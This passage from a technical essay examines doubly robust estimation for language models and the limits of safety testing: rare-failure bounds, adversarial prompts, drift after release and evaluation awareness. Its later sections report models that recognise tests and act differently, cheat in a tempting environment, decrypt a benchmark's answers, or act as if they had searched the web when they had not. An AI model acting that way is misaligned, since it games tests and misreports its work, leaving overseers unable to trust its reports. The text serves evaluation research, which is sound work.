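The correction is always zero because all answers from the same chain have the same weight, and their residuals from their own average add up to zero. The score is therefore the plain average of the log-probabilities, and double robustness adds nothing to it. For example, suppose three answers from the first chain have log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, and one answer from the second has −1.0. The first term is $0.75 \times (-0.4) + 0.25 \times (-1.0) = -0.55$, which is also the average of the four numbers.

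The score is also not a causal effect, because it doesn't compare the question with any alternative. Nguyen and colleagues justify the estimator by treating biases from the model's training as hidden confounders that affect both the question and the answer. But the model's training affects how it answers and can't affect which question a researcher submits, so it is part of the behavior under study.

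The average log-probability can still be a useful measure of confidence. Nguyen and colleagues multiply it by each aspect's weight to decide how much that aspect counts. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the software presumably converts them before using them as weights. The system abstains if the answers under different aspects disagree too much, or if their combined embedding is close to that of a phrase such as "I don't know".

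The next table shows accuracy with GPT-4.1. A result counts as correct if it is a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one. The last column gives the results when every aspect receives the same score.

| Dataset | Direct prompting | Best rival method | Full method | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 83.8% | 88.1% | 91.4% | 86.2% |
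| KUQ, known unknowns | 74.8% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| AVeriTeC, fact-checking | 62.0% | 62.7% | 65.9% | 63.9% |
| AbstainQA, academic questions | 64.2% | 69.3% | 69.6% | 67.4% |

The score adds 2 to 5 points, so it is informative. With two smaller models, the full method narrowly lost to a rival in three of eight comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues chose the method's settings using 200 questions from these four datasets, which may inflate the results.

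Confidence can't reveal an error that all the aspects share. In 170 of the 273 wrong decisions about whether to answer on AbstainQA, the model should have abstained, but the aspects neither contradicted each other nor indicated doubt.

The experiment does measure a causal effect by comparing the full method with direct prompting on the same questions. On the 84 unanswerable questions in TruthfulQA, the method raised the number of correct abstentions from 40 to 81. The researchers assigned the treatment, which is the whole procedure, and observed the outcome with and without it for each question. This comparison doesn't require AIPW and is much better evidence about abstention than $\hat\tau$.

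### Causal preference optimisation

Training uses the same formulas for another purpose. The estimate becomes an objective, and the software adjusts the model's weights to increase it. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* introduced a method of this kind in 2024, causal preference optimisation, for data where each reader gives a numerical response to one text. Its doubly robust version estimates the average response to the model's own texts as

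$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(s_i)}{p(s_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat g(s_i)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[\hat g(s)].$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the model writes text $s$, $p(s)$ is the probability that a reader received it, and $\hat g$ predicts the response. The estimate is unbiased if either nuisance function, $p$ or $\hat g$, is correct. The paper argues that $p$ is always correct because the experimenter assigned the texts at random.

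That argument conflicts with the overlap condition. If each of $n$ stored texts has probability $1/n$, every other text has probability zero, but a language model can write almost anything. The residuals then correct $\hat g$ only on the stored texts, and even there the correction is nearly zero. For example, a text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a ratio of about 0.000002 when $n$ is 10,000. Treating the stored texts as a sample from a wider distribution makes overlap plausible, but $p$ is then unknown. The experiments used a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on the stored texts to estimate $p$, so the guarantee for known probabilities does not cover them.

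Doubly robust training of Llama 2 7B had mixed results. The researchers trained the model to write less hateful comments and, separately, to write texts that increased support for the Hong Kong protesters. GPT-4 compared the trained models' texts on 2,000 prompts per task. On hateful comments, the doubly robust version significantly outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and training with the outcome model alone. On Hong Kong, a version without an outcome model outperformed the doubly robust version and both baselines. The paper suggests that the Hong Kong responses were too hard to predict for an outcome model to help.

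In another experiment, the researchers tested robustness by reversing the sign of every response used to train the outcome model. Results from training on the outcome model alone got significantly worse, as expected, but results from the doubly robust version improved, which the theory does not predict and the researchers do not explain.

GPT-4's judgments are also weak evidence about readers. On 200 pairs of Hong Kong texts, its agreement with people was 0.219, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People agreed with each other less, at 0.170. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 is a reasonable substitute for a human judge, but the figures suggest that people had no clear shared preference for GPT-4 to match.

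### Doubly Robust Alignment

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the more common kind of preference data, in which a person chooses between two responses to a prompt. A reference policy generated both responses. The treatment is the response, and the estimand is the probability that people prefer the new model's response to one from the reference policy. The two nuisance functions are an estimate of the reference policy, $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a preference model, $\hat g$, which predicts how often people prefer the first of two responses.

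Let $Z=1$ if the person preferred response $r_1$ to $r_2$, and $Z=0$ otherwise. With $w_a = \pi(r_a \mid x)/\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_a \mid x)$, each comparison contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,r,r_a)\big] + \frac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2)\big(Z-\hat g(x,r_1,r_2)\big).$$

Suppose the preference model gives the two responses equal chances, the person prefers the first, and the ratios are 2 and 0.5. The correction is $0.5 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.375$. It raises the estimate because the new model is relatively more likely to write the response the person preferred.

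In Xu and colleagues' training method, the bias depends on the product of the errors in two nuisance functions. Standard training methods lack this protection. PPO-based methods train the model against a fitted reward, so errors in the reward affect the result directly. DPO-based methods skip the separate reward model but depend directly on the reference policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the two errors enter their method's shortfall from the best model in its class only as a product.

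The proof assumes that the ratios stay below some constant. For long responses that constant can be enormous, as in the estimates from another model's logs, and the bound grows with it. The bound also includes $\sqrt{v/n}$, where $v$ measures the complexity of the class of models. A language model with billions of weights probably has a $v$ far larger than the number of comparisons, in which case the bound exceeds 1 and rules out no result. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap the ratios. Capping them stabilises training, but a correct reference policy may then no longer remove all the error in a wrong preference model.

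One paper tested double robustness directly on generated film reviews, where the true preference probability was 0.681. The test used random numbers as the wrong preference model and the model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. Over 500 simulations, the error was small with enough data if either the preference model or the reference policy was right. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons. This is good evidence that the estimator works for a known target with a modest difference between models.

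The training experiments used conversations with an assistant and summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries, the new method's output won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons with seven DPO variants, with GPT-4o as the judge. On conversations, the version with a standard preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO and was about equal to DPO.

### A robust objective and a trained model

A guarantee for the training objective does not show how well the trained model performs, because training searches for a model with a high estimated score and so tends to favour models whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 100 candidate models each have a true win rate of 50% against the reference, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 55%. In the 2024 paper, the reported "expected reward" comes from the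 same doubly robust formula that the method maximises, so it has this weakness unless the researchers estimated it from fresh reader responses.

Both papers also compare new responses to held-out prompts, which is better evidence. But language models judged these comparisons, so the win rates still need correcting with a random sample of human labels. Even then, a higher win rate would only describe average preference on those prompts. It would not show whether the trained model refuses less often or treats groups of users differently, because the objective doesn't estimate either.

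### Neural networks as estimators

Much work on targeted learning instead uses neural networks to estimate effects in other data. *Targeted Deep Architectures* (Li, Mccoy and colleagues, 2025) builds TMLE into a network that predicts outcomes. Ordinary training minimises prediction error, which can leave bias in the estimated average effect. The method freezes most of the network's weights and adjusts a small set, often in the final layer. It finds the direction of the adjustment by regressing each observation's influence function on the gradients of the training loss, and repeats the step until the average correction is negligible.

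One series of updates can target many quantities at once, such as the survival probability at each time point. The method reduced bias and improved coverage on a standard benchmark for treatment effects and on simulated survival data. An analyst could use such a network to predict refusals from prompts, but the result would still depend on ignorability and overlap.

Conan's (2025) thesis, *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, examines the internals of networks that estimate nuisance functions for TMLE. Conan uses tools developed partly to understand language models, such as probes, which test whether a network's activations encode a given variable. A probe could show that a propensity network has encoded a recorded confounder, but it can't reveal an unrecorded one. Conan also notes that a network may encode information without using it.

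### Audits, reasoning traces and activations

Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata's study of election answers is a demographic audit. Its doubly robust design is sound because the researchers controlled both the treatment and which responses humans rated. Its conclusion covers the average difference in ratings for the questions and the ways of stating race or party used in the study.

The abstention study shows that a formula applied to reasoning traces can easily stop doing what it was designed to do. A researcher can measure the effect of a trace by giving the model the same question with two different traces and comparing the answers. But if the treatment is an attribute of the trace, such as an expression of doubt, the researcher has to estimate its propensity, as with any other generated text.

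Researchers can also change activations, the internal numbers a network computes while processing an input. Conan describes activation patching, which runs a network on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. The change in the output is the effect of that replacement. An analyst studying refusals could copy an activation from a polite prompt into the run on a blunt one and measure the change in refusal probability. The analyst can observe both outcomes and so does not need a propensity. But the copied activation may also carry other differences between the prompts, such as length and topic, so this too is a compound treatment.

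The table compares the main uses.

| Use | Treatment and who assigned it | Nuisance functions | Overlap | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimisation | Whole prompts, run by the researchers on every question | Expected score and expected prompt coordinates | Complete for stored prompts, not shown for new ones | A slightly better ranking of prompts, with no test against confounding |
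| Abstention score | No contrast; software picks reasoning chains at random | Chain frequencies and average log-probabilities | Irrelevant, since the correction is zero | A useful confidence score |
| Causal preference optimisation | Texts, assigned to readers at random | Text probabilities and predicted responses | Assumed, and doubtful if only stored texts count | Better output than the baselines on some tasks, by GPT-4's judgment |
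| Doubly Robust Alignment | Responses, sampled from a reference policy | Reference policy and preference model | Assumed, with capped ratios | Double robustness on film reviews; often higher win rates with GPT judges |
| Targeted neural networks | Treatments in benchmark and simulated data | Networks for outcomes, with a propensity model | Depends on the dataset | Better effect estimates in those data, nothing about language models |
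| Election-answer audit | Stated race or party, set by the researchers | Known labelling probability and judge scores | Holds by design | Average differences in ratings for the tested questions |

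## From an average effect to a guarantee

A decision to release a model usually depends on stronger claims than one about an average difference, like the difference in the election-answer audit. For example, it may depend on the claim that the model is safe for every group of users, or that it will behave after release as it did in testing. An interval for an average can't support such claims without more evidence.

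### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose polite wording raises the refusal rate by 0.10 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.10 on the other half. The average effect is zero, and more data only narrow the confidence interval around zero. A company that saw this result and made all its prompt templates polite would increase refusals on half of its traffic.

If the log records what distinguishes the two halves, the analyst can average the AIPW terms within each half separately, but this takes more data. In a randomised test with separate polite and blunt prompts and refusal rates near 30%, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 requires about 660 prompts. If the subgroup of interest makes up 5% of traffic, a random sample needs about 13,000 prompts to include 660 from it. The analyst can avoid the larger sample by sampling the subgroup directly, but only if they know in advance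 which subgroup matters. Testing ten subgroups, with a correction for multiple testing, takes about 1.7 times as many prompts in each.

A subgroup effect is still an average, so it too can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. Meincke and colleagues showed that running each prompt many times under both wordings reveals the effect on that prompt, but this method covers only the prompts tested.

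### Rare failures

Suppose a model produces no failures in 3,000 independent trials. All the outcomes are the same, so the usual standard error is zero and the 95% interval has no width. The analyst needs an exact calculation instead. If the failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

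The bound applies if prompts are drawn in the same way as the test prompts and the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Even with a bound of 0.1%, a service with a million similar conversations a day could have 1,000 failures a day.

A much larger study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, shows what a stricter bound requires. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next response. They used these simulated conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 known ways. After GPT-5.4's release, they also searched about 700,000 samples of real traffic for new kinds of misbehavior and found none.

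They calculated that this search would have at least a 95% chance of detecting every new kind with a true rate of 0.00286% or more, which corresponds to about 20 expected cases. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the search finds every kind with ten or more cases in the sample. The evidence for the second assumption is thin, because it comes from one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers' automated audit would have caught this before release. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, by contrast, has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

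### Why weighting can't supply missing failures

Weighting changes how much each observed failure counts. If the data contain no failures, the weighted total is zero whatever the weights are. AIPW's outcome model can't correct this, because it is fitted to the same failure-free data.

The analyst can instead sample from a model that fails more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples responses from it, and weights them by importance ratios to estimate how often the original model would fail on the same prompt. Suppose the original fails once in 100,000 responses and the unsafe version once in ten. Then 1,000 responses from the unsafe version contain about 100 failures, and if each has a ratio of about 0.0001, the estimate is one in 100,000. Sampling the original directly would take about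 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. However, the ratios can become erratic for long responses, as they do with ordinary logs, and the estimate misses any kind of failure the unsafe version doesn't produce.

Another option is extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a bad response and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of prompts. The paper used this trend to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested. The forecast is not a bound, because it depends on the trend continuing.

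### Prompts that an adversary chooses

An average failure rate can be tiny even when some prompts often cause failures. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's failure rates in production with its rates on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused misbehavior before.

| Type of content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in production |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.0634% |
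| Violence | 16.9% | 0.0137% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.0390% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0046% |

For violence, the rate on challenging prompts was about 1,200 times the production rate. A determined attacker could push the rate higher, because these prompts came from ordinary traffic and nobody had optimised them against GPT-5.4.

The extremism row shows that a hard test can also miss failures that occur in production. The challenging prompts produced no such failures, although the production rate had risen more than fivefold since GPT-5.2. Across three releases, production rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 comparisons. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these, and the simulated conversations did so in 12.

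Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always makes a model fail and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 0.01%, and a test of 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of including no prompt that causes failure. An adversary who finds such a prompt can make the model fail every time. Repetition also helps an adversary, because a prompt with a 0.1% failure rate will produce at least one failure in 3,000 independent attempts about 95% of the time.

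A test can bound the worst case over a short list of prompts. To show with 95% confidence that each of 100 prompts has a failure rate below 0.1%, an analyst needs about 7,600 responses to each, or 760,000 in total, with no failures. The result does not bound the failure rate on any prompt outside the list.

### Changes after the test

The users, model version, hidden instructions and judge can all change after the test.

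Williams and colleagues measured how much such changes mattered. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, they simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The change in conversations mattered less than differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product's environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

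Behavior can also change without a new model. For the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although updates to the hidden instructions may explain part of this. Accuracy also depended on the choice of conversations, with an average error of 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44-fold for WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024.

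When the judge is the concern, the analyst can repeat the residual check that exposed the "unhelpful" policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend running it separately for each new model, period or group of users. With 100 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.25, the smallest shift that the check has an 80% chance of detecting is

$$(1.96+0.84)\times\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.07.$$

A passed check therefore bounds the shift but does not rule one out. For example, if the mean residual is 0.02, the check passes, but the 95% interval runs from −0.029 to 0.069.

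A more informative check is to set the largest acceptable shift in advance and require the whole interval to fall within that limit. If there is no real shift, about 260 labels give an 80% chance of meeting a limit of ±0.05, and about 1,600 give the same chance for ±0.02. The labels have to come from the new setting, so nobody can run this check on future users before release.

### Models that recognise a test

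A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Let $Y(a,c)$ be the outcome under wording $a$, with $c=1$ if the context looks like a test and $c=0$ if it looks like ordinary use. A test of politeness estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)],$$

but a claim about deployment concerns

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)].$$

This is a failure of consistency, because the treatment in the test is polite wording in something that looks like a test, while the deployed treatment is polite wording in ordinary use. Suppose that a model refuses 20% of polite prompts and 30% of blunt ones in tests, but 10% of both in ordinary use. A perfectly randomised test will give an estimate of −0.10 even though the deployed effect is zero. Better nuisance functions can't fix this, because every observation has $c=1$.

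Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which ones came from tests. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. In a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

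Recognising a test does not have to change behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Other experiments found large effects, but in different directions:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Anthropic's models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line that called it a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.
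- *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes a hidden instruction telling the model that safety researchers would review its response. It lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusals of harmful requests by 34 percentage points and raised those of a Qwen3 model by 22.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests.

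The experiment with Fable 5.2 covers only one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. It also measures the effect of an explicit announcement in an already artificial setting, which may differ from the gap between a test and real use. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison comes closer to measuring that gap, but it requires the real and test situations to be equally difficult.

Hsu and Arnesen also offer a possible explanation for the mixed results. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. The correct objective and an incorrect one moved the rate substantially in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request as a test of its abilities than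 when it took it as a test of its limits.

An analyst therefore can't apply one correction for test recognition to every model, and knowing how often a model recognizes tests isn't enough to calculate one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that an internal review linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic published little or nothing about how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the models' behavior.

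### Whether realistic prompts close the gap

Real conversations are much harder to recognize as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own behavior and had monitors read its reasoning.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated from real prompts | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
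| Reasoning about the oversight process | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

This is strong evidence that realistic prompts reduce recognition, but weaker evidence that they make behavior match production behavior. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the production rates, but the forecasts overall were no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The 21-fold miss shows that a simulation can be hard to recognize and still be wrong for other reasons.

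A low detection rate may also understate what a model can recognise. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model lowered the measured AUROC by up to 0.08. Williams and colleagues ran a harder check for coding agents, showing a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same conversation and asking which was real. At first, the model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. An outside evaluator would rarely have all of these.

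### Repeated tests and repeated looks

A 95% interval has its stated error rate if the analyst fixes the question and the sample in advance. If an analyst tests 20 unrelated changes that have no effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Choosing prompts after seeing the results causes a similar problem. A team that fixes every failure on a list of prompts and then retests the same list will find few failures, however often the model fails on other prompts.

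Held-out prompts solve this problem the first time the team uses them. If the team changes the model in response to the result, the next test on those prompts is no longer independent. Prompts can also leak. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model in some cases recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

Preregistration lets readers see what researchers changed later, though it doesn't prevent mistakes. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts beat estimates based on the challenging prompts, with $p = 0.006$. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had weakened those estimates, and correcting it raised $p$ to 0.047. They advise against calling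 the final result confirmatory.

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the error rate. An analyst who looks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first result below $p = 0.05$ will report a nonexistent effect about 19% of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that allows for this. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the condition, for a true value $\theta^*$ and an interval $C_\tau$ at any stopping time $\tau$:

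$$P(\theta^* \notin C_\tau) \le \alpha.$$

The analyst can then stop whenever the interval is narrow enough, but the interval is wider than an ordinary one. A common version for normally distributed data, tuned for a planned sample size, is about 1.5 times as wide at that size, so it needs about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision.

Continuous monitoring does not remove the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited set of prompts. *CELEUS* (2026) divides the permitted error between estimating the risk on the available prompts and generalising to the population they came from. If an analyst scores all 1,000 randomly sampled prompts and the model fails on 20% of them, the population failure rate is still uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points. A confidence sequence also assumes that the estimand stays fixed, so it gives no protection if the team changes the judge or the model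 halfway through.

### Dependent turns and agents

The bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean trials requires independent trials. Suppose the 3,000 responses come from 300 conversations with ten responses each. If outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the responses carry as much information about the average as

$$\frac{3000}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.3} \approx 811$$

independent ones. Clustered standard errors, which treat each conversation as one unit, account for this when there are many conversations and some variation in the outcomes. If there are no failures, the clustered standard error is zero too, and the data can't reveal the correlation. The safe choice is to count conversations. Zero failures in 300 conversations gives an upper bound of about 1% of conversations, ten times the original figure.

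Clustering also assumes that separate conversations do not affect each other, which may be false for agents that share files, memory or the web. In its BrowseComp report, Anthropic lists contamination between agents as a new problem. If one agent leaves an answer where later agents can find it, a thousand runs may contain little more information than one. The analyst should reset the environment between runs and block agents from writing to anything that later runs can read. Otherwise, the analyst should count all runs that share an environment as one trial.
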